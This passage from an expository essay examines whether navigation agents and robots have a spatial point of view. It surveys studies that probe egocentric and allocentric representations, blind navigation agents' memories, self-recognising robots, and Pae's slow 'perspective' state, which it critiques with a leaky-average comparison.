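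The objection is stronger for an agent that has finished training. Derstroff and colleagues produce their relative coordinates with a short, fixed calculation between the game and the network. If that calculation counts as part of the agent, the agent receives absolute coordinates, just like the one it outperformed. Its input is relative only if the calculation is treated as separate from the agent. The agent behaves the same under either description, so whether it has a point of view can't depend on which one we prefer.

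Knowing an agent's input is also not enough to tell whether it has a functional perspective. The agents with map vision that reached the food in 78% of games must have used the food's position relative to their own in some form, although their input did not supply it. An agent with egocentric input could ignore it and follow a fixed route. To find out which locations an agent uses, researchers have to examine how it responds to changes or what it represents internally, including any frames it has developed itself.

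Centring a scene on the player requires identifying which object is the player and where it is. In most of these experiments, the designer supplied this information in code, so the simulated agent did not have to work it out. A robot gets some of this information from the way its sensors are attached to its body.

The inference from better learning to experience is weaker still. A frame helps when it keeps the relations that matter for a decision in a constant place, whether or not the thing at the centre perceives anything. In table football, the ball-centred frame made the difference between winning and losing almost every point, but this gives no reason to think that the ball experiences anything.

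## What trained navigation agents represent inside

Researchers can't tell which frame a trained network uses just by looking inside it. The activity of its hundreds or thousands of units changes at every step, and no labels show whether that activity represents a place on a map or a direction from the agent.

### How researchers identify a frame

One method, taken from research on rats, is to put the agent at many points in a room and record where a single unit becomes active. If the unit is active near the north-east corner whichever way the agent faces, it is allocentric, meaning its activity is tied to the room. If it is active whenever a red post is two metres ahead, wherever the post and the agent are, it is egocentric. The agent has to face several directions at each point for this to work. If the post never moves and the agent always faces north, a unit for "post two metres ahead"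 will be active in only one place, two metres south of the post, and will look allocentric.

Researchers can also train a probe to read a quantity, such as the agent's position, from the combined activity of many units. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds that what people mean by a mental model commonly involves a function from neural activity to some aspect of the world. A successful probe is such a function.

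Decoding a quantity from an agent's network activity with a probe does not show that the agent uses it. The information may have come straight from the input. If a network receives its map position as input, that position can often be decoded from its activity even before training, so researchers compare trained networks with untrained ones.

A probe may also compute the lamp's egocentric position itself instead of reading it from the network. Suppose a robot's network encodes the robot's map position, its heading and the lamp's map position, but never combines them. A flexible probe could learn the conversion formula and output that the lamp is 4 units ahead and 3 to the right. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it could subtract one position from the other but could not rotate the result by the heading. A linear probe's success would therefore be better evidence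 that the network had made the conversion.

A network may compute a quantity that its later layers don't use. In the food task of Labash and colleagues, probes could decode whether the dominant agent saw the food, even from agents that often made the wrong move. To show that an agent uses a quantity, researchers have to change the internal activity that encodes it and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected.

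### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, combined several of these methods. They trained agents with no camera, touch sensor or microphone to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the starting point. The agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and it had to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. It was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. The network had no component designed to hold a map.

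At every step the agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to its starting pose. A sensor calculated the position and heading by adding up the agent's movements without error. The agent also received its last action and, once it was within half a metre of the goal, its distance from the goal. Wijmans and colleagues call this coordinate system "agent-centric", but it stays fixed to the starting pose as the agent moves, so it is allocentric.

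| Information | Where the agent got it |
|---|---|
| Its position and heading relative to the start | Supplied at every step |
| The goal's position relative to the start | Supplied at every step |
| The distance and compass direction of the goal | Available from the input by subtraction and simple geometry |
| Whether the goal is to its left or right | Not supplied; depends on its position, its heading and the goal together |
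| Whether its last move hit something | Not supplied; the agent had to compare its action with the resulting movement |
| Where the walls and open floor are | Not supplied; the agent had to gather this over many steps |

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in houses that were new to them. They scored 62.9% on a measure that compares each route with the shortest one and counts failures as zero. A comparison agent, programmed to head straight for the goal and follow any wall it hit, always arrived but scored only 46%, even when it was told at each wall whether to go left or right.

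The agents needed memory to reach their goals. When the researchers limited it to the current observation, success fell to almost zero. An agent with so little memory still has the goal's location but has no record of whether it has already tried to get past the wall in front of it. Success kept rising until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travelled 89 metres on average. These agents had trained with unlimited memory, so part of the drop may have come from suddenly losing something they relied on. Agents trained with limited memory from the start did better, but even those with 256 steps, the longest limit the researchers could train with, did not match agents with unlimited memory.

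The agents also learned to detect collisions. If an agent commands a forward move and its position barely changes, something is probably in the way. Animals can make the same kind of comparison with an efference copy. A linear probe on the agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and 10 of the memory's 3,072 units were enough for 96%.

### Moving one agent's memory into another

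Wijmans and colleagues tested what else the memory held by letting one agent travel from start to goal and then copying its final memory into a second agent with the same design. The second agent had to make the same trip, and it scored 85.0% for efficiency, compared with the first agent's 62.9%.

Only part of that gain came from the transplanted memory. The researchers also tested second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that they had moved along the same route. The trained agent's memory gave a 13-percentage-point advantage over both. This measures its contribution more fairly than the full 22-point difference, partly because all the second agents skipped the 5% of attempts in which the first agent had failed.

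The second agent cut out detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited. The memory was just as useful for travelling back from the goal to the start. A wall on the agent's left on the way out is on its right on the way back, so a simple sequence of turns and bumps would have helped much less.

The transplant shows that the memory contains spatial information that a similar network can learn to navigate by. It is less direct evidence about the first agent, because the second was itself trained to use such memories. The experiments that limited the first agent's memory partly address this, since they show that the agent depended on what had happened hundreds of steps earlier.

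The researchers then trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, showing which areas near its route were open. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the drawn and real floors overlapped by the total area the two covered together. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. If the drawn and real floors were equal in size, a score of 32.5% would mean that they shared about half their area. Some of the detail came from what the decoder had learned about houses. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The plans were allocentric because the researchers trained the decoder to draw them that way, so they are not evidence that the memory itself is allocentric.

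The agent's memory kept information selectively, depending on the goal. In a sample of 216 routes, 62% included at least one excursion, a loop that brought the agent back to roughly where it had been. The agent's past positions were harder to recover from its memory if they lay on such a loop. The memory had largely lost these loops, which had not helped the agent reach its goal. This selectivity distinguishes the blind agent from the warehouse computer that lists every shelf around an idle forklift. The agent also has to turn relative to its own heading to reach a goal given in fixed coordinates, so its policy must in effect account for where the goal is relative to its body. That is good evidence of a functional perspective, although the actions are the only egocentric part of the input.

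The result did not clearly carry over to agents with a depth camera. Untrained networks gave slightly better floor plans than trained ones on the original measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but a second measure favoured the trained networks (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents build such maps only when the task has no easier solution, and a sighted agent can look at a wall instead of remembering it.

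"Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents" does not claim that its blind agents have a "cognitive map" in the sense used by the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel. An animal with such a map can reach a goal from any starting point without being told where that point is, whereas these agents were always given their position.

### Two tasks and two sets of actions

Whether an agent develops an egocentric or an allocentric code may depend on its task. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) tested this in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*. Their simulated agent saw a square room through a wide-angle camera and received no coordinates. In the "guidance" task, it had to find a fixed, unmarked spot using the coloured walls as landmarks. In the "aiming" task, it had to reach a red cylinder that moved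 every ten trials.

The agent could choose between allocentric actions, such as moving in a fixed compass direction, and egocentric actions (going forward, turning left or turning right). It came to prefer allocentric actions for guidance and egocentric ones for aiming.

The researchers then trained agents that had only one set of actions. They learned both tasks with either set, so solving a task does not show which frame an agent uses. Aiming took much longer to learn with allocentric actions, whereas guidance took about as long with either set. The difference was clearer when agents faced starting points or cylinder positions not used in training. Agents with the less suitable actions performed worse, and in guidance their disadvantage grew with room size.

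Vijayabaskaran and Cheng classified the network's units by recording each unit's activity across the room while the agent faced each of six directions. They called a unit place-like if it was active in one area that stayed in the same place when the agent turned, and an egocentric vector unit if its area of activity kept a fixed distance and direction relative to the agent's heading.

Place-like units emerged in agents that learned guidance with allocentric actions, and vector units predominated in agents that learned aiming with egocentric actions. Neither the task nor the type of action was enough alone. Agents that learned guidance with egocentric actions developed no place-like units, and agents that learned aiming with allocentric actions developed far fewer vector units.

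Part of the reason is that the network estimates the value of each action, and the agent usually takes the best one. If the goal is due north, "go north" is a good action whichever way the agent faces, so units that ignore the agent's heading are useful. "Go forward" is good only when the agent faces north, so the network needs units that reflect the agent's heading.

All the agents received egocentric images, so those with place-like units had learned to treat different views from one spot as the same place. This is part of converting an egocentric frame to an allocentric one, and nobody programmed it. The agents with the clearest map-like code never had to learn to convert it back into their own frame, because the simulator carried out commands such as "go north". A real robot would need something to turn that command into wheel movements.

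The researchers also added noise to particular units. In guidance with allocentric actions, disrupting place-like units harmed performance most, which is evidence that the agent relied on them. In aiming, disrupting a single unit of any type ruined performance, so the test didn't show that vector units had a special role.

Many units fitted neither category neatly. Some were active in one part of the room, but only when the agent faced certain directions. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng conclude that egocentric and allocentric codes lie at opposite ends of a continuum, and that the task and the available actions shift the mixture towards one end or the other. If so, there may be no single answer to which frame a network uses, even with only 50 units in the layer they studied.

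### A map made of sequences

An agent may also have a usable map without coordinates. *Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learns only from sequences of observations and actions. Suppose a robot passes a window, sees a door, and then comes to a lift. Elsewhere it passes a plant, sees an identical door, and then comes to a staircase. The robot can tell which door it has reached only from what came before. The model therefore learns two hidden states for the same image, called clones, and links them to other states by the actions that lead from one to the next.

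In one test, the agent received egocentric views of a room and could face four ways at each location. The model learned four states (clones) per location, one for each heading, without receiving the agent's location or heading. If the experience had been allocentric, with observations that did not depend on heading and compass moves as actions, one state per location would have been enough. So the frame of the input and actions affects whether the model's graph has to distinguish headings as well as places.

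Raju and colleagues call the result an allocentric map, since the connections between clones stay the same as the agent moves. But the graph has no origin or axes, so it isn't strictly a frame of reference. Its links can also be egocentric actions such as "turn left". The agent can still plan with it by choosing a target clone and working out which actions lead there. If something blocks the route, the agent can replan from its current position. After learning one room, the model could also find shortcuts across the middle of a second room with the same layout, where the agent had only walked around the edge.

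A tuning map, which marks on a floor plan where a clone was active, looks like a record of one place. Raju and colleagues call this reading "purely an interpretive convenience for the experimenter", because the agent has no floor plan and uses the clones by following the links between them. A place-like unit in another network might also look tidy partly because of how the researcher chose to plot it.

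### Separate values for places and views

*Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation*, by Shani and Dayan (2026), keeps the egocentric and allocentric frames separate from the start, which avoids the problem of reading them out of a network. The agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid to find a reward, among U-shaped barriers that can trap it. It receives its map position and a small egocentric view. For each, it learns a successor representation, which predicts how often it will encounter each position or view in the near future if it takes a given action. It uses these predictions to estimate the action's value in each frame, then adds the two values.

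Suppose the reward lies straight ahead, beyond a barrier. The allocentric part might give "go forward" a value of 5 and "turn left" a value of 4. If the egocentric part subtracts 3 for moving into a barrier and nothing for turning, the totals are 2 and 4, so the agent turns left.

In the experiment, the allocentric values rose smoothly towards the reward and were largely unaffected by the barriers. The egocentric values were lower for moving into barriers and higher for following walls that led to the reward. Every 1,000 episodes, the researchers moved the barriers and the reward. The full agent still avoided the barriers because a barrier straight ahead looked the same in its new position. An agent that learned with only the allocentric part got caught in the new barriers and avoided empty squares where old ones had been.

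The advantage was smaller when different worlds shared less local structure and when the agent could see further. A longer view contains more detail, so the agent is less likely to see exactly the same view again.

Shani and Dayan compare what the egocentric part learns to a rule about "the-barrier-that-I-am-facing", rather than a particular barrier on the map. Despite the "I" in that phrase, the agent needs no symbol for itself. Its egocentric values guide its next action, so it clearly has a functional perspective. However, the researchers decided in advance that it would have two frames and programmed the conversion between them.

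### Larger agents and learned world models

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in a world of 96 by 96 squares. The agents could see only a small area of it. Linear probes could recover an agent's position relative to its starting point, including its positions 50 to 100 steps in the past and future. When the researchers expressed the same movements relative to the agent's body, the probes did no better than chance.

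This is weaker evidence than it seems that the agents had an allocentric map and no egocentric one, because the researchers had also trained the network to report the agent's position relative to the start. Without that extra training, the probes could not recover the agent's position at all, and the agents did worse in large worlds. The map was therefore largely a result of the extra training. The egocentric probes that failed were also looking for the agent's own past and future movements. Food and predators appeared in a view centred on the agent, so it could have responded to their positions relative to itself without encoding its own movements that way.

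*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, by Li and Liu (2025), adds an intervention. Their agent saw only the 3 by 3 squares around it and learned to solve new mazes without being trained to report its position. The researchers identified the patterns of activity most closely related to the shapes of its paths. Disturbing those patterns doubled the length of its routes and halved its success. The agent evidently depended on them, but a general loss of performance doesn't show which spatial frame the patterns are in. To find out, the researchers would have to shift the activity in one direction and see whether the agent veered relative to the maze or relative to its own last movement.

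Similar findings are beginning to come from physical robots. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) analysed 262 runs by a fast-moving robot in a real environment. It found that the robot's memory contained parts of the scene's layout, information from earlier exploration and "somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon".

Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts how their situation will change. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Dreamer, a widely used design whose latent state has one part that carries information forward from earlier steps and another that represents what remains uncertain given the current observation. The model also predicts rewards. This design does not require the latent state to be egocentric or allocentric.

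In *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026), a navigation model for a camera-guided robot learns to predict its own internal representation of what it will see 0.4 seconds later. Decoders recovered free space, the distance to visible surfaces and the layout of objects more accurately from this prediction than from the features that four standard vision networks computed from the actual future image. The distances are measured from the camera, so at least part of the decoded information is egocentric.

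The prediction also helped the model act, reducing the share of runs with a collision from 18.05% to 13.45%. Training the model to predict a standard network's features instead raised the share to 22.00%. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that asking whether a learned model helps an agent act is a stronger test than probing it. The prediction as a whole passes that test, but the collision figures do not show which of the decoded quantities prevented the collisions.

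*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) supports the earlier finding that an agent's frame depends on what its training demands, and extends it to much larger systems. It compares language models that learned to navigate grids from different kinds of route. In a model trained on foraging routes, linear probes recovered map coordinates almost perfectly (R² of about 0.93). Models trained on shortest paths had no map this clear, and one of them represented locations on opposite sides of the grid's central line almost identically.

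### Treating the present view as one of several

An agent that can convert between its egocentric frame and a map might seem closer to having a point of view than one that only reacts to what is ahead, especially on Schellenberg's view that perceivers treat their own location as one of many. Such an agent could register that the barrier ahead would be on its left if it were somewhere else, whereas an agent with only an egocentric frame has nothing to compare its present view with.

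Converting between fixed and egocentric directions doesn't by itself show that an agent registers its view as one of many. Shani and Dayan's agent has a built-in rule that turns "north" into "turn left" when the agent faces east. The rule uses the agent's current heading without representing any other heading it might have had. Designers can also combine the two frames for practical reasons. *Allocentric Memory, Egocentric Acting* (2026) describes a drone that navigates over a city using a stored map. In one comparison, describing the map's squares in fixed coordinates instead of relative to the drone brought it 8.91 metres closer to its target on average. The fixed coordinates helped because they didn't change every time the drone moved, which gives no reason to think the drone registered its view as one of many.

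A system can even state its heading correctly and then fail to use it. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) tested language models on text descriptions of grids. When a model had to locate objects relative to a given heading, it sometimes stated the heading correctly in its written reasoning but then gave an answer that would be right only for someone facing up the grid.

To treat a view as one of several, a system has to represent both what stays the same across views and what changes. Place-like units represent only what stays the same, because they respond the same way whichever direction the agent faces, while egocentric vector units represent only what changes. Networks with a mixture of units, like those of Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, may represent both, but their agents had no memory and no way to work out what they would see from elsewhere.

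The model of Raju and colleagues comes closer because it has a separate state for each of four headings at a location and can work out which view would follow a turn. The graph doesn't label the four states as views of one place, but they form a loop, since four quarter turns bring the agent back to the first. An agent that used this structure to choose where to look next would, in a practical sense, be treating its current view as one of several.

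*Theory of Space* (2026) includes questions that could help test for this ability in models that explore a space and then report on it. In one, the model gets a new position and heading and must work out where an object would be relative to itself. In another, it gets a description of what it would see and must work out where it would be. Correct answers to both would show that it can convert in each direction. The evidence would be stronger if the model also used the ability unprompted, for example by moving to one side because it expected to see what a barrier was hiding.

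Even then, the agent could have a functional perspective without the conversion, though the conversion would add to it. The map lets the agent separate how things are arranged from where they lie relative to its body. But a satellite navigation system can perform the same conversion for someone else when it redraws its map from the driver's position.

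## Agents designed to have a perspective of their own

The navigation agents described so far developed whatever internal frame their tasks rewarded. Some researchers have instead set out to give a robot or program a self or a perspective, and have built in the parts they think this requires.

### Robots that recognise their own effects

A research group led by Don Perlis at the University of Maryland came across one such part by accident. They had programmed a robot called Alice to respond to the name of another robot, Julia, by pointing and saying, "I see Julia and I am pointing at her." Alice repeated this every few seconds until someone stopped it, because its microphone was picking up the word "Julia" in its own sentence.

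Brody, Perlis and Shamwell (2015), in *Who's Talking?*, proposed an efference copy as a solution. While Alice speaks, it compares the sound file it is sending to its loudspeaker with what its microphone picks up, and ignores the incoming sound if the two match. A list of everything Alice had said would not be enough, because a person might later use the same sentence as a command. In a small test with four sentences, noise made even the correct sentence a poor match, though a better one than two clearly different sentences. A sentence with "cheesed" in place of "pleased" matched better than the correct one. The method can therefore distinguish Alice's speech from a very different sentence, but not from a near copy spoken at the same moment.

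A year later, Brody, Barham and colleagues (2016), in *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction*, connected this comparison to a program that reasons with symbols. The robot now acts on a command only if it is not saying the command itself. If it speaks and hears nothing, it asks whether its microphone is muted. This gives the robot a small part of what Perry lacked in the supermarket, a link between information from outside and his own actions.

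The group mostly avoids claims about experience. In the 2016 paper, they write of a "representation of agency" instead of the usual "sense of agency" to avoid suggesting that the robot feels anything. In *The overlooked role of self-agency in artificial systems*, Goldberg, Brody and colleagues go further and describe the earlier system as one that "understands itself to be speaking", which is a generous way to describe a comparison between two sound signals. They also argue that robots need a spatial sense of self. To find out whether there is milk in a fridge, a robot has to know that the juice cartons in front block its view and that it could move them.

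An efference copy helps only if the robot can predict the effects of its own actions, which is hard to learn. A robot that learns to walk on a flat floor will count the pull of gravity among the effects of its own movements, so its predictions would fail on Mars. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, have the agent also learn what happens when it does nothing. Its own effect is then the difference between what happens when it acts and what happens when it doesn't. In the striped drum, if the stripes drift at 30° per second while the robot is still and at 50° per second when it turns, the robot causes 20° per second of the drift. The method assumes that the drum turns at the same speed whatever the robot does.

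Other robots learn models of their own bodies. In *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024) review this work, including a star-shaped robot that continually models its own structure. They call it uncontroversial that a robot with directional cameras and microphones has a point of view "in the literal sense", because nothing else can occupy its position at the same time. This is only a geometric viewpoint. They add that a robot with a suitable model of its whole body would have Blanke and Metzinger's weak first-person perspective, and that robotics is "well advanced" towards the organisation that Blanke and Metzinger require for minimal selfhood.

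Prescott and colleagues also point out that few robots have a skin, and that hardly any sense their internal condition as animals sense hunger or breathlessness. Some critics think that adding such sensors would not be enough, because a robot's activity, unlike an animal's, does not keep it in existence. Prescott and colleagues mostly discuss the self in thought and action, so their optimism about organisation is not evidence that any robot has experiences.

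### A slow state kept apart from the policy

Hongju Pae, of the Active Inference Institute in California, starts from a different idea of perspective, which comes from Husserl and later phenomenologists. The same half-filled glass may look like plenty to an optimist and too little to a pessimist. On this account, the difference is already in how the glass appears to them, before they make any judgement about it.

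In *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, Pae (2026) derives four requirements for a perspective from this idea. It should affect everything the agent does, operate without the agent representing it, change how the agent handles information, and persist over time. Pae designs the agent to meet the first three requirements and tests whether it meets the fourth.

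The agent has a fast state, z, which encodes what it currently senses, and a slow state of twelve numbers, called g. At each step the agent updates g by the rule

g_t = (1 − d) g_{t−1} + d h_t,

where h_t is a new candidate value that a recurrent network computes from the current perception and the last action. If d is small, g keeps most of its old value at every step. Training also penalises g for changing quickly. The policy uses both z and g, but the training signal that improves the policy cannot alter g, so g does not become a tool for choosing actions.

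The agent lives in a grid of three zones, each 5 squares by 9. The zones have the same layout, but the noise in the agent's eight sensor readings has a standard deviation of 0.6 in one zone, 0.3 in another and 0.05 in the third. The agent receives no external reward. It learns to predict its next readings, and its policy is trained to select actions that keep the prediction error low. Pae trained the agent for 48,000 steps and repeated the training with five random seeds. By the end, the agents spent nearly all their time in the quietest zone.

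In the test, Pae swapped the noise settings of the two outer zones every 40 steps. An agent resting in the quiet zone would start to receive very noisy readings, which would become clear again 40 steps later. To track g, Pae reduced its twelve numbers to a single score, measured along the direction from the average g under one setting to the average g under the other.

The score rose gradually after a swap in one direction and fell gradually after a swap back. Pae calls this directional hysteresis, a lag that depends on the system's previous state. The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the five possible actions, fluctuated a lot but differed little between the two kinds of swap. Pae concludes that the lag in g is "a measurable signature of perspective-like subjectivity in machine systems".

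### What a leaky average would do

A much simpler device provides a check on that conclusion. The comparison that follows is an analysis of Pae's result, not part of the study. A leaky average keeps 95% of its old value at each step and adds 5% of the newest input:

m_t = 0.95 m_{t−1} + 0.05 x_t.

This has the same form as the update rule for g, with d = 0.05 and the raw input in place of the network's candidate. Suppose x is 0 while the readings are clear and 1 while they are noisy. If m has settled at 0 when the noise begins, it reaches 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n noisy steps.

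| Steps since the change | Share of the change covered |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 80 | 98% |

With swaps every 40 steps, the leaky average m settles into a cycle between about 0.11 and 0.89. It is 0.31 five steps after the noise starts and 0.69 five steps after the noise stops, although it would be higher in the first case if it followed only the current input. So m lags behind the input, depends on its history, and moves in opposite directions after the two kinds of swap. A single spreadsheet column can compute it, and nobody would say the column has a subjective perspective.

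Pae built in the slowness of the state g through both the update rule and the penalty on change, though g could still be doing something more interesting, since its candidate values come from a trained network. The choice of score also guaranteed part of the result. If the two averages that define the direction come from the same test runs, the average score must be higher under one setting than under the other whenever g's averages differ. A slow quantity with different averages under two alternating settings will tend to rise after one swap and fall after the next.

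Pae's own criterion is stricter and requires the two paths to differ in shape, not only in size. A leaky average produces paths that are mirror images. A g that adapted quickly to noise but returned to normal slowly would go beyond a leaky average and be more like a person who becomes wary after one bad experience. Pae describes the result as a gradual increase one way and a gradual decrease the other, which fits mirror images equally well. Even a real asymmetry could have a mundane cause, such as a network that responds more strongly to noisy readings than to clear ones.

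The contrast with the policy is also weaker than it looks. Entropy measures how spread out the choices are, not which ones they are. A policy that goes right 80% of the time has the same entropy as one that goes left 80% of the time, if both divide the rest equally. The policy could therefore have changed its preferred direction after every swap without changing its entropy. Pae also measured g along the direction that best matched the two settings, while entropy was not fitted to them in this way.

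The first study does show that a state shielded from the policy's training signal can still carry information about how noisy the world has recently been. Some of that may not be due to learning. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence in Active Inference Agents* (Pae, 2026), a follow-up with 30 seeds, measured how far a state's future depends on the state as a whole and not just on its separate parts. The measure was far higher for g than for z, but it averaged 2.98 in untrained networks and only 1.42 in trained ones. Training changed the make-up of the measure more than it increased its value.

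Pae accepts that this design cannot separate the effects of a perspective from those of learned recurrence in general. The planned controls include comparison signals that vary as smoothly as g does, which would serve much the same purpose as the leaky average. Another planned control is to remove the barrier between g and the policy's training signal and see what changes.

Pae ends the first paper with a different proposal, to intervene on g directly by changing it while holding the agent's other components fixed, which researchers on causation write as do(g). A tester could take the value g has after a long noisy period and insert it while the readings are clear. If the agent's predictions or actions then changed, g would be affecting how the agent deals with its present situation. A column in a spreadsheet would fail this test because it is connected to nothing. But a leaky average that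 fed into the policy would pass, so the test can show that the agent uses g but not that g deserves the name "perspective".

### Letting the slow state change perception

The second study comes close to carrying out this proposal. In *Same World, Differently Given* (2026), Pae lets g alter the agent's encoding of its readings. The encoder first produces sixteen numbers from the eight readings. From the previous value of g, the agent then computes a multiplier and an offset for each:

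z = (1 + γ) z_raw + β.

If one of the sixteen numbers is 0.5, a γ of 0.4 and a β of 0.1 turn it into 0.8, while a γ of −0.2 and a β of 0 turn it into 0.4. The same readings can therefore lead to different perceptual states. The agent also sets its own update rate for g, between 0.03 and 0.30 per step.

Pae trained the basic agent first, then froze everything except g and the parts around it. Each of 30 runs had 50 ordinary episodes, 50 with four short distortions of the readings, and 50 more ordinary ones. Pae then passed 25 fixed observations through the encoder twice, once with the g from the end of the run and once with g set to zero. The final g increased the total variance of the encodings by a median of 67% and rotated their main axis by a median of 25.5°. Increasing all the multipliers uniformly could not have rotated the axis, so g was changing the relative weight of different features.

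This is good evidence that g affects perception in this agent, whereas a plain leaky average with no outgoing connections would not. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the agent's history, because an agent with a different past would not have a g of zero. The first and last blocks, which had the same conditions, offer a more relevant comparison. Between them, five of the sixteen multipliers shifted in a consistent direction across runs. But the agents had also trained for another 100 episodes in between, and agents that never encountered the distortions might have shifted in the same way. Pae does not report the same count for those agents.

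Pae did make that comparison for the update rate. The rate fell by a median of 0.044 in agents that had been through the distortions and by 0.003 in agents that had not. In a statistical model that accounted for runs sharing a first-stage agent, the estimated difference was 0.028, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.058. Pae calls this directional evidence rather than a confirmed effect.

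If the effect is real, slow averaging can't explain it. Even at the lowest permitted rate, 0.03, a leaky average retains only 0.97³⁰⁰, or about 0.01%, of its starting value after one episode of 300 steps. The recurrent network's own loop or changes in its trained weights must preserve anything that lasts for dozens of episodes. That would be a more interesting kind of history than the lag in the first study, though any learning system's weights change.

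Pae also tested fixed update rates. The overall size of g kept growing at a rate of 0.05, stayed roughly flat at 0.80, and grew and then leveled off only with the self-adjusting rate. Pae takes this to distinguish the agent from ordinary recurrent networks, and contrasts g with a belief about the current state of the world. Two ideal reasoners with the same belief should act alike however they reached it, whereas a perspective is supposed to keep traces of how it formed. The self-adjusting rate does produce a distinctive pattern of growth, but the experiment doesn't show that this pattern belongs to perspectives, and ordinary recurrent networks can also learn when to update their memory.

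The agents' movements hardly changed between the first and last blocks. Pae had frozen the policy, which made large changes unlikely, but the policy still received the altered perceptions. So g changed how the agent encoded its surroundings but had little effect on where it went, whereas a functional perspective would ideally affect both.

### A body to look after

The third study, *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026), adds something for the agent to care about, in a limited sense. A number represents the viability of the agent's body, and it tends to rise near the top of a 15-by-15 grid and fall near the bottom. Sensor readings become clearer towards the right. The agent receives only a compressed version of the number, along with noisy hints about the four squares next to the agent.

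The agent learns to forecast how each action would affect its viability. A separate training step, which Pae calls conation, pushes the policy towards actions with good forecasts. Errors in the bodily forecasts also feed into g. Pae trained 30 agents with both links and 30 with each link removed. The best zone is the top-right ninth of the grid, where an agent that wandered evenly would spend 11.1% of its time.

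| Version of the agent | Time in the best zone | Time at the bottom | Shift in g after a bodily shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both links | 69.0% | 2.2% | 0.25 |
| No link from bodily forecasts to the policy | 38.4% | 14.6% | 0.19 |
| No link from bodily errors to g | 70.1% | 2.2% | 0.04 |

Agents without the first link still made accurate forecasts but acted on them much less. Agents without the second link looked after themselves just as well as the complete agents. In this experiment, the bodily signal therefore guided behaviour through the policy, and its route into g made no visible difference to where the agent went. Pae presents this as a separation between being affected by one's body and being disposed to act on it. The result also means the part Pae calls the perspective did not make the agent seek out a good place.

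The last column of the table comes from a test in which Pae lowered the agent's viability for 20 steps and then tracked g for another 80. Pae treats the remaining shift in g as a trace of bodily history. But the viability equation preserves 99.5% of the previous value at each step. If a shocked agent and an unshocked one moved through the same squares, 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%, of the difference in their viability would remain after 80 steps. The shift in g could therefore partly reflect the body's current poor condition rather than a trace of its past.

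Pae then inserted the shocked values of g into agents receiving identical inputs, and found that these values changed how the agents combined bodily and external information. This is another do(g) intervention, and it again shows that g has effects inside the agent. Pae states that the results do not show that the agent is conscious. The critics whom Prescott and colleagues describe would add that the agent monitors a number and does not maintain a body.

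### A stance and a place

In these studies, "perspective" means an agent's stance towards the world rather than its position in it. Pae defines it in the second paper as the agent's "own accumulated stance". Two people sitting next to each other may have nearly the same view of a room while one finds it threatening and the other finds it dull. If the first person crosses the room, their view changes, but they may still find the room threatening.

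Each agent has a location and senses the squares around it. The arrangement of these squares is centred on the agent but does not turn with it, so it is not strictly egocentric. However, Pae's measurements of g concern noise and bodily condition, not where anything lies relative to the agent. A program that read only share prices could have a slow state like g that calm and turbulent markets pushed in different directions. It would then have a stance in Pae's sense without perceiving anything from a location, so a stance is not enough for a spatial point of view.

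Whether a spatial frame needs a stance is less obvious. A functional perspective doesn't seem to need one. A robot that turns towards a lamp 4 units ahead and 3 to the right uses the lamp's location to guide its movement, whether or not its past has made it wary of lamps. The blind navigation agents' memories were relevant because they helped the agents get round walls, not because they gave the agents an attitude to walls.

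The argument for a stance is stronger when it concerns experience. Phenomenologists hold that whatever appears to someone appears in some manner, such as inviting, threatening or indifferent. A bare set of coordinates has no such manner. Phenomenal interface theory has a related requirement, since it adds subjective value to the bee's spatial model. That value need not be slow to change, though, because how much a bee values clover can change with its next meal.

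The argument does not establish that a point of view requires anything like g, whether or not indifference counts as a stance. If indifference counts, the requirement is easy to meet without a slow state that accumulates history, because a robot that always treats lamps in the same way also has a stance. If indifference does not count, the claim seems false of ordinary perception, since people are indifferent to many of the walls and pavements they see and still see them from where they are.

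A stance could still enrich a point of view that an agent already had. Suppose a tester placed two copies of a navigation robot on the same spot, facing the same way, with a lamp in view, and gave them values of g from different histories. If one drove up to the lamp while the other kept its distance, and both steered correctly relative to their own wheels, g would change how the robot treated a location without changing the location. None of Pae's three studies combines a stance with a spatial frame in this way.

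## Tests of whether vision-language models take the camera's viewpoint as their own

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Companies now build robot controllers on such models and train the controllers on video from cameras worn on people's heads. NVIDIA trained its humanoid robot model GR00T N1.7 on 20,854 hours of this video, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) studies the effect of increasing the amount from 100 to 50,000 hours.

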